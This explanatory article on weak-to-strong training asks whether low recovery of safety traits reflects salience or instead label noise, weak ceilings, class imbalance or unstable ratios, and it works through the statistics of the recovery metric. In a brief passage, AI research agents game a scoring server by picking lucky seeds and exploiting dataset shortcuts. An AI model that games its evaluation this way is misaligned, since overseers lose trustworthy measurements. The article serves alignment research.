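# Label noise, weak ceilings and metric artifacts as explanations of poor safety-trait recovery in weak-to-strong training

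## The experiment, the recovery ratio and the salience explanation

Weak-to-strong training is an experimental method in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A small language model learns a task from correct answers and then labels new examples. A much larger model trains on those labels, mistakes included, and researchers measure how much it outperforms the small one. The small model represents a human supervising an AI system more capable than any person.

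Recovery varies widely by task. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) found that on standard language benchmarks, their largest models often recovered more than half of the gap between the small model's score and the score the large model reaches when trained on correct answers. The same procedure recovered about a tenth of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

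The low figure for predicting preferences could have several causes, which cannot be told apart from the number alone. Large models may have no clear internal grasp of what people value, in which case imperfect supervision could not bring it out. That would be worrying, because predicting preferences is much closer than reading comprehension to what safety researchers want to train for. But a flaw in the labels, the reference model or the arithmetic can also produce a low figure.

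### Three training runs

The method dates from December 2023. OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), presented it as an analogy that researchers could test without waiting for superhuman systems. Each experiment needs a dataset with ground-truth labels, a way of scoring, and three rounds of fine-tuning, or further training of a pretrained model on a particular task.

Burns and colleagues first split the labelled data in half, keeping items that shared a question or a premise on the same side. They fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on one half with its ground-truth labels, then used its predictions on the other half as the weak labels. A model does far better on items it has trained on than on new ones. If the supervisor had labelled its own training data, its labels would have been close to the ground truth, and the larger model would have had a much better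 teacher than intended.

The larger model, or strong student, trained only on the weak labels. On the language benchmarks these were probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, and the team stopped training early based on how well the student matched weak labels on held-out items. Stopping at the best ground-truth accuracy would have given the student information that the experiment is supposed to withhold, but Burns and colleagues tried it as a check. It raised recovery on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points compared with the end of training, so students had been learning some of their supervisors' errors during training.

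In the last run, another copy of the larger model trains on ground-truth labels and serves as the reference point, called the strong ceiling. Burns and colleagues write that, intuitively, its score should correspond to "everything the strong model knows". That is an assumption, because the ceiling is a trained model like the other two and can fall short of what the larger model could do with cleaner labels or better training.

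The team ran the experiment on pretrained models from the GPT-4 family spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The tasks were chess puzzles, 22 public language benchmarks, and OpenAI's data for training ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts which of two replies a person would prefer. Four of the benchmarks came from ETHICS, a set of moral-judgement questions, so both the benchmarks and the reward data included safety-like tasks. The team turned every benchmark into a yes-or-no task. Where one answer made up more than 55% of a dataset, they dropped items at random until the classes were even, and they balanced the test sets too, so that guessing scored 50%. Anyone comparing a new result with theirs should check whether the new dataset was converted and balanced in the same way.

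EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, later repeated the procedure with a model of 0.5 billion parameters supervising one of 8 billion. Its version makes the bookkeeping easy to follow, with four separate sets of items:

| Set of items | Labels | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Weak training set | Ground truth | Train the supervisor |
| Strong training set | Weak labels | Train the student |
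| Validation set | Weak labels | Decide when to stop training the student |
| Test set | Ground truth | Score all three models |

Ground truth comes in at the start and at the end, which means that a faulty label can do damage in either place.

### The recovery ratio

Performance gap recovered, or PGR, puts the three test scores into one number:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the strong student's gain over the weak supervisor divided by the performance gap, which is the strong ceiling's lead over the supervisor. If the supervisor scores 0.70, the student 0.80 and the ceiling 0.90, the gain is 0.10, the gap is 0.20, and PGR is 0.5.

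A student that scores the same as its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR, and one that beats the ceiling has a PGR above 1. A student that copied its supervisor's answer on every test item, including the mistakes, would have a PGR of 0 however capable it was.

PGR can also change when the student's score does not. With the supervisor at 0.70, the student at 0.80 and the ceiling at 0.90, PGR is 0.5. Raising only the ceiling to 1.00, or only the supervisor to 0.75, lowers it to 0.33. PGR also depends on which score is used. Burns and colleagues used accuracy, while EleutherAI used AUROC, the probability that a classifier rates a random positive item above a random negative one. PGR figures computed from different scores are not directly comparable.

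The supervisor's quality affects PGR beyond its role in the formula. In the chess experiments, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. A given student has the same knowledge of chess whichever supervisor it is paired with, so the differences in its results came from the labels it received.

Training technique can matter even more. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported that two of them spent a week tuning four established methods on a chat-preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best, while AI agents searching for new methods reached 0.97. The higher figure needs some discounting because the agents could submit unlimited predictions to a server that returned their PGR, and they found ways to game the scoring, such as picking lucky random seeds. When the team applied one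 of the better methods to Anthropic's production training, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. Even after a heavy discount, though, 0.23 should be read as what those four methods could extract from weak labels on that task, not as a fixed property of human preference.

### The salience hypothesis

A student trained to copy its weak supervisor's labels can still outperform the supervisor. It could fit those labels by learning either the task itself or the supervisor's particular habits, including its errors. With unlimited data, the student learns the habits, because only they reproduce the labels exactly, and PGR falls to zero. With limited data and a few passes over it, the result depends largely on which pattern the student learns more easily.

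Burns and colleagues suggested that weak-to-strong training is feasible when the concept is "internally 'salient' to the strong model". A model that has read a great deal of text may already have a clear representation of, say, whether a review is positive. The weak labels then only have to identify that representation, and noisy labels can be enough. Where the representation is weak, the student has little to rely on except the supervisor's labelling patterns. In EleutherAI's Bayesian description, the data favour the supervisor's heuristics, while the student's prior, formed in pretraining, favours the truth. On this account salience is relative, because a concept has to be easier for the student to find than the supervisor's mistakes are.

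Under the salience hypothesis, salience leads to better recovery. Inferring from a low PGR that the model represents the concept poorly reverses the hypothesis, and is valid only if nothing else could have lowered the PGR. Burns and colleagues did not draw that conclusion from their reward-modelling result, and listed the difference between the benchmarks and reward modelling among their open questions.

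The team did look for signs of salience in three ways, one of which was prompting. If a short instruction is enough to get good answers from a model, the relevant knowledge must already be salient in it. On seven benchmarks, three of them from ETHICS, a prompt with five solved examples did about as well as full fine-tuning on many tasks, but only for the largest models. Pretraining text probably contained very similar questions, and the team suspected that this helps prompting more than fine-tuning. They also averaged the results over all seven tasks, so the average doesn't show how the models did on the moral-judgement questions.

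They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's frozen internal activations. If a probe can pick out the right answer, the model encodes that answer in a simple form. Probes trained on ground-truth labels reached 72% accuracy on average, against 82% for full fine-tuning, so the final layer encoded much of the task simply, but not all of it. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels before fitting the probe on ground truth raised the figure to 78%, so training on imperfect labels had made the correct concept easier to extract. But a probe needs ground-truth labels, and its score drops if those labels are wrong, so it can be low for the same reason as the PGR it is meant to explain.

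In the remaining test, the team changed the model by fine-tuning the student to generate all the replies in the ChatGPT comparison data, good and bad, without the human preferences. This should make the subject matter more salient without revealing which replies people liked, and recovery on reward modelling did rise. However, the test is circular as a measure of salience, because the only evidence that salience had increased was the rise in recovery that salience was supposed to explain.

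None of the three is a definition, and Burns and colleagues list "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" among their open problems.

Later work has made the idea more concrete without settling it. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) score a set of labels without using ground truth. They hide each label in turn, show a pretrained model all the other labelled items, and add up the log probabilities the model assigns to the hidden labels. A high total means the model can predict the labels well from one another, which suggests that they express a single concept. Giving every item the same label also earns a high total, so the researchers added rules of logical consistency, for instance that two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be right. Their algorithm searches for the highest-scoring set of labels and then trains the model on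 it.

To find where the approach fails, they invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better. It did no better than chance. The model could surely detect the word "sun", but it had no reason to connect the word with quality. A concept can therefore be easy to detect without being what the model thinks the task is about, and linear probes measure only how easy it is to detect. The same could happen with a safety trait. A model might clearly represent that a reply is dangerous and yet not treat danger as what makes a reply worse.

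Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, formalised the salience hypothesis. In their model, each task depends on one direction in a high-dimensional input space, and pretraining has narrowed the strong student's search to a small subspace containing that direction. They prove that weak labels are enough to find the direction, and that the number of training examples needed grows with the size of the subspace, not the full space. The weak supervisor's errors limit how precisely the student can find it. This shows that eliciting half-formed knowledge can work as the hypothesis claims. But the proof assumes that the helpful subspace exists, and it covers only two-layer networks with idealised inputs. The experiments use synthetic data, so it remains untested whether a real language model has such a subspace for honesty or harm.

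### Four rival explanations

Salience is one account of a low PGR, and there are at least four others:

- People who label safety data often disagree, through carelessness, ambiguity or differing values, so some of the labels recorded as ground truth are wrong or contested.
- The strong ceiling may itself be poor at the task, in which case there is little extra ability for weak labels to bring out.
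- One label may be far more common than the other, so that a model can reach a high accuracy by nearly always giving the common answer, whatever it has learned about the trait.
- The performance gap may be so small that chance variation in any of the three scores swings the ratio wildly.

Some of these explanations change the true recovery, meaning the share of the gap the student closes when measured on an unlimited, correctly labelled test set with a suitable score. A larger model that cannot do the task changes it because there is then less to recover. Bad labels in the training data also change it, because both the supervisor and the ceiling learn from them. A small gap on a small test set makes the estimate unreliable without changing the true recovery. Class imbalance in the test set is also a measurement problem, since the same three models can get a quite different PGR once the score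 gives both classes equal weight.

Label errors and imbalance can each affect both measurement and learning. Wrong labels in the test set make the scores inaccurate for models that may have learned the trait well, and an imbalanced training set can change what the models learn. Burns and colleagues found that some of their confidence-boosting training methods gave poor results when the training data were highly imbalanced.

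A researcher can address a measurement problem by rescoring the three trained models with a different metric or on more test items. Addressing a problem with the true recovery requires new labels or new training runs, which take far more work. Salience is a claim about the true recovery, so it becomes a candidate explanation only if the measured recovery is still low after rescoring.

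## Do safety tasks recover less? The published figures

The belief that safety traits recover badly comes largely from one comparison in Burns and colleagues' experiments, between reward modelling and ordinary language benchmarks. Later researchers have tested unsafe requests, toxicity, fairness, privacy and harmlessness more directly, but they used different models and scores, and some meant something different by "recovery" or "weak supervision". To show that safety tasks recover less, an experiment must run a safety task and an ordinary task on the same models in the same way, and very few do.

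### Reward modelling against 22 benchmarks

Weak-to-strong training usually recovered about a tenth of the gap on reward modelling, and PGR almost never exceeded 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. On the benchmarks, the median PGR stayed above 20% with very weak supervisors, and the figures above 50% came from the largest students. Both sets of results use the same model family and the same metric.

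The apparent size of the deficit depends on which supervisor and student are paired. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, median recovery on the benchmarks was about 25%, so the gap to reward modelling is closer to 15 points than 40. The paper's opening chart also uses different students, GPT-4 for the benchmarks and a GPT-3.5-level model for reward modelling. Student size cannot explain the whole deficit, though, because recovery rose with student size on the benchmarks but stayed poor on reward modelling.

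Burns and colleagues then tried to raise both figures. The extra fine-tuning on reply text, meant to raise salience, added 10 to 20 points to PGR on reward modelling, even though the ceiling model received the same extra step. Combining this with early stopping on ground truth, which no real supervisor could do, brought PGR to between 30% and 40%. On the benchmarks, an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for making confident predictions of its own, lifted median PGR from 25% to nearly 80%. So within this one set of experiments, reward modelling still recovers less than the benchmarks when each uses the best technique the team found for it.

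It is less clear whether it is a deficit in *safety*. A reply can win a preference comparison because it is more accurate, more complete or better written, and harm matters only when the request could lead to a harmful reply. OpenAI keeps the dataset private, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the comparisons depended on safety. Raters also often disagree about such comparisons, which limits any model's score.

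The experiments included purer tests of moral judgement in the four ETHICS datasets, which cover justice, deontology, virtue and utilitarianism. The paper's charts include their results, but readers can't identify them because the team replaced the dataset names with randomly ordered numbers for confidentiality. The headline benchmark figures are medians over all 22 tasks. Moral judgement may therefore have recovered as well as sentiment classification or as badly as reward modelling.

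EleutherAI could have settled this, because it ran the same benchmarks on open models and gave the benchmarks' names. The student beat its supervisor on 21 of 25 datasets. EleutherAI dropped the other four because all three models scored above 0.999 AUROC, which leaves no gap to recover. Three of those four were ETHICS datasets. A model with half a billion parameters that ranks moral judgements almost perfectly may well have found some regularity in how the items were written or converted, though EleutherAI did not investigate this. Only one ETHICS dataset remained among the 21, and its positive recovery means only that the student did better than the supervisor.

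The replication also has no reward-modelling task, so it confirms only the benchmark half of the original comparison. EleutherAI used an auxiliary confidence loss by default, whereas the headline figures from Burns and colleagues come from plain training on weak labels, but this difference turns out to matter little. The loss helped on 16 of the 21 datasets, and the improvement was not statistically significant in either of EleutherAI's tests (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079).

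### Unsafe prompts and toxic text

Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, explicitly tested safety traits, using very small models. For safety, GPT-2 small supervised GPT-2 medium on the yes-or-no task of recognising unsafe prompts. They took 6,421 unsafe prompts from two published collections, AdvBench and S-Eval. Those collections had too few safe prompts, so they had ChatGPT write the safe prompts, 5,047 of which are in the final set.

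The toxicity experiment used GPT-1 and GPT-2. The models were trained on non-toxic sentences and then continued new ones, and Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated the toxicity of the continuations. The table gives the published scores and the PGR calculated from them.

| Test | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Published PGR | PGR from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising unsafe prompts | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
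| The same, with several supervisors voting | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.863 | 0.174 | 0.174 |
| Toxicity of generated text (lower is better) | 0.259 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.373 | 0.627 |

The published toxicity recovery figure of 0.373 is wrong. Training on ground truth would have lowered the score by 0.059, and training on weak labels lowered it by 0.037, a recovery of 63%. The 0.373 is the share of the gap that remained, so quoting it as low recovery on a safety trait gets the result backwards.

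The corrected figure also deserves caution, because a model can score low on toxicity by writing harmless nonsense. The examples in the paper's appendix suggest that this happened, since the student's continuations ramble about a black knight and New York City while the ceiling model's are mostly coherent. So 0.63 measures how far the student's text moved on an automatic toxicity scale, not how well the student understands toxicity.

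The unsafe-prompt result of 0.18 looks more like the reward-modelling figure. Voting among several weak supervisors raised the student's score from 0.750 to 0.754, but PGR fell because the supervisors' score rose by more. Ye and colleagues counted this as an improvement, which is fair if the aim is a better classifier.

The study lacks a comparison with an ordinary task. Its remaining task, legal reasoning, asked whether a privacy policy excerpt was relevant to a user's question, which is closer to reading comprehension than to safety. It might have served as the comparison, but the paper charts the result without giving a PGR. Without a benchmark run on the same two GPT-2 models, 0.18 could be low because the task is about safety, or it could be normal for models of that size. Burns and colleagues did find that recovery on benchmarks was lower for smaller students.

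### Fairness, robustness and privacy

*Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a student picks up a good property of its supervisor from labels about something else. In most weak-to-strong experiments, the labels state the trait directly, for example by marking a prompt as unsafe. The paper used Pythia models, with 14 million parameters for the supervisor and 410 million for the student, and reported raw rates without a PGR.

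They measured four properties:

- Fairness, on census data where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The measure is the difference between men and women in how often the model predicts a high income.
- Robustness to unfamiliar style, meaning accuracy at judging sentiment after someone has rewritten the sentences, for instance in Shakespearean English.
- Robustness to adversarial inputs, meaning accuracy on text altered to trick the model.
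- Privacy, on emails from the Enron corporation. The researchers gave the model the start of an email it had trained on and counted how much of the rest it reproduced word for word.

With plain weak labels, students were more robust than their supervisors on both tests, but fairness stayed the same and privacy got worse. The team then added a penalty that pushed the supervisor towards each property during its own training. This improved the labels, but robustness to unfamiliar style was the only property on which the student still beat its supervisor, with 75% against 72%. On adversarial inputs, the penalty raised the supervisor from 71% to 78%, and the student no longer beat it.

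Applying the penalty to the student as well produced gains over the supervisor in fairness and both kinds of robustness. But the student is then trained directly to be fair, rather than relying on weak labels to bring fairness out. The gain in adversarial robustness also disappeared with a 70-million-parameter supervisor.

Privacy never transferred from supervisor to student. Without privacy protection, the supervisor reproduced 18% of the held-back text and the student reproduced 45%. When both were trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can influence a model, these figures fell to 14% and 26%. The strong ceiling was also no more private than the supervisor, so there was no positive gap to recover. Larger models memorise more of their training data, and a student trained on its own batch of emails will memorise some of them regardless of its supervisor.

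These results are weak evidence about salience. Robustness improves with capability, since a model that understands English better is harder to confuse with Shakespearean vocabulary. Greater capability does not similarly lead a model to treat men and women alike when the labels only record predicted income. Privacy depends on what the student stored during training, not on whether it recognises a concept, so weak labels have nothing to elicit. The privacy result belongs in a list of safety properties that fail to transfer, but it is not evidence that models represent safety badly.

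### Harmlessness and honesty since 2025

Harmlessness would be the most useful safety trait to compare with a benchmark, but recent studies have mostly trained on harmlessness data for other purposes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used it to check a theory. The study split a dataset of paired replies, one preferred as more harmless, into three sets of 4,000, and trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes to predict the preferred reply. This applies the reward-modelling experiment's design to an explicit safety trait. Testing the same models on SciQ or another benchmark as well would provide the missing comparison.

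In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) trained models on two sets of human preferences that cover harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. They measured the share of a student's errors that the student made confidently while the supervisor was close to undecided. They call this "blind-spot deception", although it involves no intent to deceive. The share was highest where the student's confidence varied most. Two students with the same PGR could differ a lot on this measure, and the one that is more often confidently wrong would be the worse choice for a safety classifier.

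The phrase "weak supervision" can also mislead. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes removing the existing safety training from models of one to two billion parameters, then making them safer through repeated rounds of automated feedback. The resulting models did 17.1% better on a set of attacks than models trained on a large human-labelled safety dataset, and 12.3% better on the SaladBench benchmark. These results are encouraging for automated safety training, but they can't be compared with a PGR because they are measured against the starting model and human-labelled data, not against a weaker supervisor and a ceiling.

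*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) trained strong classifiers on the labels of weak ones to decide which text to remove before pretraining a model. When the labels applied to whole documents, the strong classifier did consistently worse than the weak one. It did better when they applied to individual tokens, the word fragments that models read. The filter had the same purpose in both cases, so a single low figure for one label format is little evidence about how well a model represents the subject.

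Published recovery figures for honesty and truthfulness are scarce, if there are any. Existing probe results suggest that such a figure would depend heavily on the dataset. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, using examples of different kinds of truth and lying. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind. Probes for any of five types of truthfulness also worked on the other four. But a probe trained on sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, failed on those five, and one trained on another form of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28, far below chance.

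Probes trained on every kind of dishonesty at once worked well throughout, so the model does have some general representation of truth. These probes used correct labels and don't directly show what happens with weak ones. But a weak supervisor that labels one kind of dishonesty might elicit what the model knows about that kind without affecting sycophancy, and PGR would then depend on which kind the test set contained.

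### How much ordinary tasks vary

A figure of 10% or 18% is low compared with 50%, which is a typical value for the largest students across many tasks. Results on individual capability tasks vary far more widely. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports results for students trained on three of the original 22 benchmarks. With GPT-2 as supervisor and an auxiliary confidence loss, PGR was 61% on SciQ (science exam questions), 27% on CosmosQA (common-sense reading) and −11% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage).

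Changing the supervisor to Qwen-1.8B raised recovery on BoolQ, which contains no moral content, from −11% to 33%, while recovery on SciQ stayed near 60%. With GPT-2 as supervisor, a method that makes selective use of weak labels raised BoolQ recovery to 15%.

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports CosmosQA figures for a different set of models. A student of the small model OPT-1.3B recovered 22% or 30% of the gap, depending on whether training included the confidence loss. The student's accuracies were 0.687 and 0.704, so a difference of less than two points in accuracy produced a difference of more than eight points in PGR.

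Recovery of 18% on unsafe prompts would therefore not be unusual for a common-sense reading task. The reward-modelling figure is low, but still above the worst result for BoolQ. Attributing a low figure to safety requires testing the same models on both safety and non-safety tasks.

### Were the benchmark figures too high?

The recovery figures for non-safety tasks may also need correcting because of pretraining leakage, which occurs when a model has already met something close to the test material in its pretraining text. Burns and colleagues listed leakage among the main limits of their method and gave SciQ as the example, since simple science questions like the ones in that dataset almost certainly appear online. A student that has already seen such questions answered depends less on the weak labels, so the team warned that its results could be too optimistic.

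Leakage would raise recovery on benchmarks more than on reward modelling, because OpenAI's private comparisons are less likely to have appeared on the web. This would widen the deficit even if models had no weakness in representing preferences. The high SciQ figure above is consistent with this explanation, but one dataset isn't enough to establish it.

A comparison in *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) shows how large the effect of prior knowledge can be. It used five multiple-choice benchmarks, three of which (SciQ, OpenBookQA and Social IQa) were also among the original 22. The supervisor, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, averaged 43.1%. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 73.8% before any training on the tasks, 74.7% after training on weak labels, and 81.2% after training on ground truth.

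Put those scores into the PGR formula and weak-to-strong training appears to work very well:

PGR = (74.7 − 43.1) / (81.2 − 43.1) = 0.83

But the untrained model's 73.8% gives a PGR of 0.81, so almost all of the apparent recovery was there before any training on weak labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring from the untrained student instead of the supervisor, and by that measure the weak labels recovered only 12%. Unlike supervisors in the standard experiment, theirs had no training on the tasks, which widens the gap between supervisor and student. Even so, training it on correct labels would have raised its score only to 49.6%, and the untrained student's PGR would still have been 0.77.

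Weak labels helped other models more. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 went from 79.4% untrained to 86.0%, with a ceiling of 87.0%. A high untrained score doesn't prove leakage, because a model can answer a science question through general competence as well as through memory. Either way, a PGR measured from the supervisor's score counts knowledge the student could already use as a gain from weak labels. Anyone with a low figure on a safety task should also score the untrained student, to see whether it had more to learn from the labels there than on the benchmarks.

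Wen and colleagues come closest to a fair test. They used the same two models, Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 billion, on three yes-or-no tasks: predicting preferences between chat replies, checking solutions to maths problems and checking computer code. They chose datasets that models could not solve by recalling pretraining text, and removed patterns that gave away the answer. On the coding task, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at each difficulty level so that a model could not score well by guessing that hard problems have wrong answers.

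With those precautions, most of the methods they tuned by hand had a PGR of around 0.2. Their best hand-tuned result on chat preference, 0.23, should be compared with that figure. If preferences were unusually hard to bring out, maths and code should have recovered clearly more, but there is little sign that they did.

This doesn't settle the matter. The team tested on harder or different data as well as on data like the training set, which Burns and colleagues did not do, and that could have lowered all three figures for reasons unrelated to leakage. The precautions were also incomplete, since the AI agents that later worked on these tasks still found shortcuts in the maths and code data. And a 4-billion-parameter model may not clearly represent whether a proof or a program is correct, in which case a lack of salience could explain all three low figures. The salience hypothesis could then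 still be right, but safety would not be a special case.

Weak-to-strong training can also succeed without leakage. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise vision models that had learned from images without any labels. The students did much better than AlexNet on a task whose answers they could not have seen. So leakage may explain part of the benchmarks' lead, but no published experiment has measured how much.

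Only one clear deficit remains, in reward modelling. It appears in one family of models, compared against benchmarks those models had probably seen in training. Harmlessness and honesty still lack a comparison with ordinary tasks. A researcher who gets a low figure for either can make that comparison by running the same models on an ordinary benchmark, preferably a recent or unpublished one, and scoring them with the same metric. The table shows how reliable each published comparison is.

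| Study | Safety or preference result | Ordinary-task result | Like for like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 0.23 at best on chat preference | Around 0.2 for most methods on maths and code | Yes. Same models, score and precautions against recall |
| Burns and colleagues | About 10% on reward modelling | Often above 50% for the largest students, about 25% with the smallest supervisor | Mostly. Same model family and score, but the benchmarks were probably more familiar from pretraining |
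| EleutherAI | Above 0 on one ETHICS dataset | Above 0 on 20 other datasets | Same models and score, but no separate figure for ETHICS |
| Ye and colleagues | 0.18 on unsafe prompts, 0.63 on toxicity (corrected) | Legal reasoning, in a chart only | No. The two safety tests use different models and scores |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | No gain in fairness or privacy from plain weak labels | Gains in robustness | No. Same models, but the properties differ in kind and there is no PGR |
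| *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* | Student worse than supervisor on documents, better on tokens | None | Only between the two ways of labelling |
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | None | −11% to 61% with GPT-2 as supervisor | No safety task |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | None | 12% to 91%, measured from the untrained student | No safety task, and not PGR |

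## Check the gap: when the ratio is too unstable to read

The gap is the first thing to check when PGR is low, because this check takes the least work. It needs the three test scores and the size of the test set, but no new training. Every score has some chance error, and if the ceiling scores only slightly higher than the supervisor, small errors in the scores become large errors in PGR. A PGR of 0.1 may then be compatible with no recovery, full recovery or anything in between.

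### How errors in the scores reach the ratio

A model's score would be slightly different on a different sample of test items. The standard error is how much the score typically varies from sample to sample. For accuracy, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the accuracy and n is the number of items. A model that gets 80% right on 1,600 items has a standard error of one percentage point.

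The effect on PGR depends on which of the scores is off. Suppose one of them comes out too high by a small amount d:

- If it is the student's, PGR rises by d / gap.
- If it is the ceiling's, the gap widens and PGR falls by about PGR × d / gap.
- If it is the supervisor's, the gain and the gap both shrink by d, and PGR falls by about (1 − PGR) × d / gap.

When the errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard errors) add up, each multiplied by the square of its effect:

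var(PGR) ≈ [var(student) + PGR² × var(ceiling) + (1 − PGR)² × var(weak)] / gap²

If each score has a standard error of 0.01 and PGR is 0.5, the part in square brackets is 0.0001 × (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.00015, and its square root is 0.0122. The standard error of PGR is then about 0.06 with a gap of 0.20, and about 0.41 with a gap of 0.03. A 95% range extends roughly two standard errors either way, so with the smaller gap it runs from about −0.3 to 1.3, even though the scores are equally precise in both cases.

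At a PGR of 0.1, the formula gives the supervisor's variance a weight of 0.81 and the ceiling's a weight of 0.01. Chance error in the supervisor's score therefore counts almost as much as chance error in the student's, while chance error in the ceiling's hardly counts. If only a few repeat runs are possible, they are more useful for the supervisor and the student when the PGR is low.

The formula usually overstates the error from the test set, because all three models answer the same items. An unusually hard sample lowers all three scores, and a shift common to all three cancels out of both differences. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 0.41 to 0.29. A researcher who has kept the models' individual answers can account for this with a bootstrap, which randomly draws a sample of the same size from the test set with replacement, rescores all three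 models on it, and repeats the process about a thousand times.

Resampling test items doesn't capture variation between training runs. The same model trained twice with different random seeds, which set things like the order of the training examples, will get different scores. The variances should include this variation too, and measuring it requires repeated training runs.

### Two published tasks, one steady and one not

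If only the student's score varies, the error on PGR is the student's error divided by the gap between the supervisor's and the ceiling's scores. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* reports both scores and PGRs, averaged over three runs with standard deviations, so we can check this formula. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, a student supervised by Pythia-1.4B had an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. Dividing 0.009 by 0.042 implies a gap of 0.214, which is close to the actual gap of 0.213 between the supervisor's accuracy of 0.685 and the ceiling's 0.898.

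The match also means that the ± leaves out any variation in the supervisor and the ceiling. If they varied between runs as much as the student did, the ± would be 0.052 instead of 0.042. The ± also leaves out uncertainty from the choice of test items, which were the same in every run. With about 1,000 items, this adds a standard error of up to 0.076, more than the variation between runs. Even with all of this included, the ratio is clearly above 0 and below 1, because the gap is wide.

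The paper's other task, slot filling, has much smaller gaps. The model picks out details, such as the name of a restaurant, from requests to a home assistant. The ceiling scored 0.748 on a scale that gives partial credit, and the five supervisors scored between 0.651 and 0.680.

| Supervisor | Gap | Student's score | Published PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-1B1 | 0.097 | 0.690 ± 0.021 | 0.399 ± 0.220 |
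| GPT2-Large | 0.088 | 0.687 ± 0.011 | 0.303 ± 0.125 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.083 | 0.660 ± 0.059 | −0.066 ± 0.715 |
| TinyLlama | 0.072 | 0.667 ± 0.006 | 0.000 ± 0.084 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.068 | 0.702 ± 0.007 | 0.320 ± 0.095 |

The PGR for OPT-1.3B is too unstable to interpret. Adding an auxiliary confidence loss to that student's training raised its PGR from −0.07 to 0.37, but its average score rose by only 0.036, well within the spread of the first three runs.

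The TinyLlama row probably contains a misprint. A student at 0.667 with a supervisor at 0.676 has a PGR of −0.125, not the reported 0. A student at 0.676 would have a PGR of 0, so 0.667 may be 0.676 with two digits transposed. Because the gap is only 0.07, this small difference in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.125. Readers can catch the discrepancy only because the paper prints the raw scores.

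The same arithmetic applies to safety results. Ye and colleagues' PGR of 0.18 on unsafe prompts came from a gap of 0.138. If each score had a standard error of 0.01, the PGR's standard error would be about 0.09 and its 95% range would run from roughly 0 to 0.37. That range includes both no recovery and 0.25, the median for benchmarks with the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

### Fieller's interval

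The ± itself becomes misleading when the gap is small. It assumes that PGR responds to small errors in a straight line, which is a good approximation when the gap is wide and a bad one when the divisor is close to zero. A method named after the statistician E. C. Fieller avoids dividing altogether. For any candidate value r of the true PGR, calculate

student − r × ceiling − (1 − r) × weak

If the scores had no error, the gain minus r times the gap would be exactly zero at the true r. With real scores, this difference has a variance of var(student) + r² × var(ceiling) + (1 − r)² × var(weak), when the errors are independent. The 95% interval contains every r for which the difference is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. This condition is a quadratic in r, and its roots are the ends of the interval.

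The table compares the two methods for a measured PGR of 0.5, with a standard error of 0.01 on each score.

| Gap | Standard error of PGR | 95% range from the standard error | Fieller's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.26 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.98 | −0.08 to 1.08 |
| 0.03 | 0.41 | −0.30 to 1.30 | −1.59 to 2.59 |
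| 0.02 | 0.61 | −0.70 to 1.70 | Every value |

The interval in the last row is unbounded because the gap is not clearly above zero. For extreme values of r, positive or negative, dividing the expression by its standard error gives nearly the same magnitude as dividing the gap by its standard error. If the gap is less than 1.96 times its standard error, the interval therefore can't exclude those values. Here the gap has a standard error of 0.014, so the interval is unbounded when the gap is below about 0.028.

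An unbounded interval is the correct result when the gap could be zero, not a failure of the method. The ratio could then be enormous, and a finite range would overstate how precisely the scores determine it. Occasionally the interval is unbounded but excludes a range of middle values, including zero. This happens when the student clearly beat its supervisor but the gap may still be zero, so zero recovery is ruled out but very large positive and negative values are not.

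For a low PGR, it matters most whether the interval includes the value that an ordinary task would give, here 0.5. With the same standard errors and a gap of 0.20, a PGR of 0.10 has an interval from −0.04 to 0.23, which excludes 0.5 but not 0. With a gap of 0.05, the interval runs from −0.74 to 0.58 and includes both.

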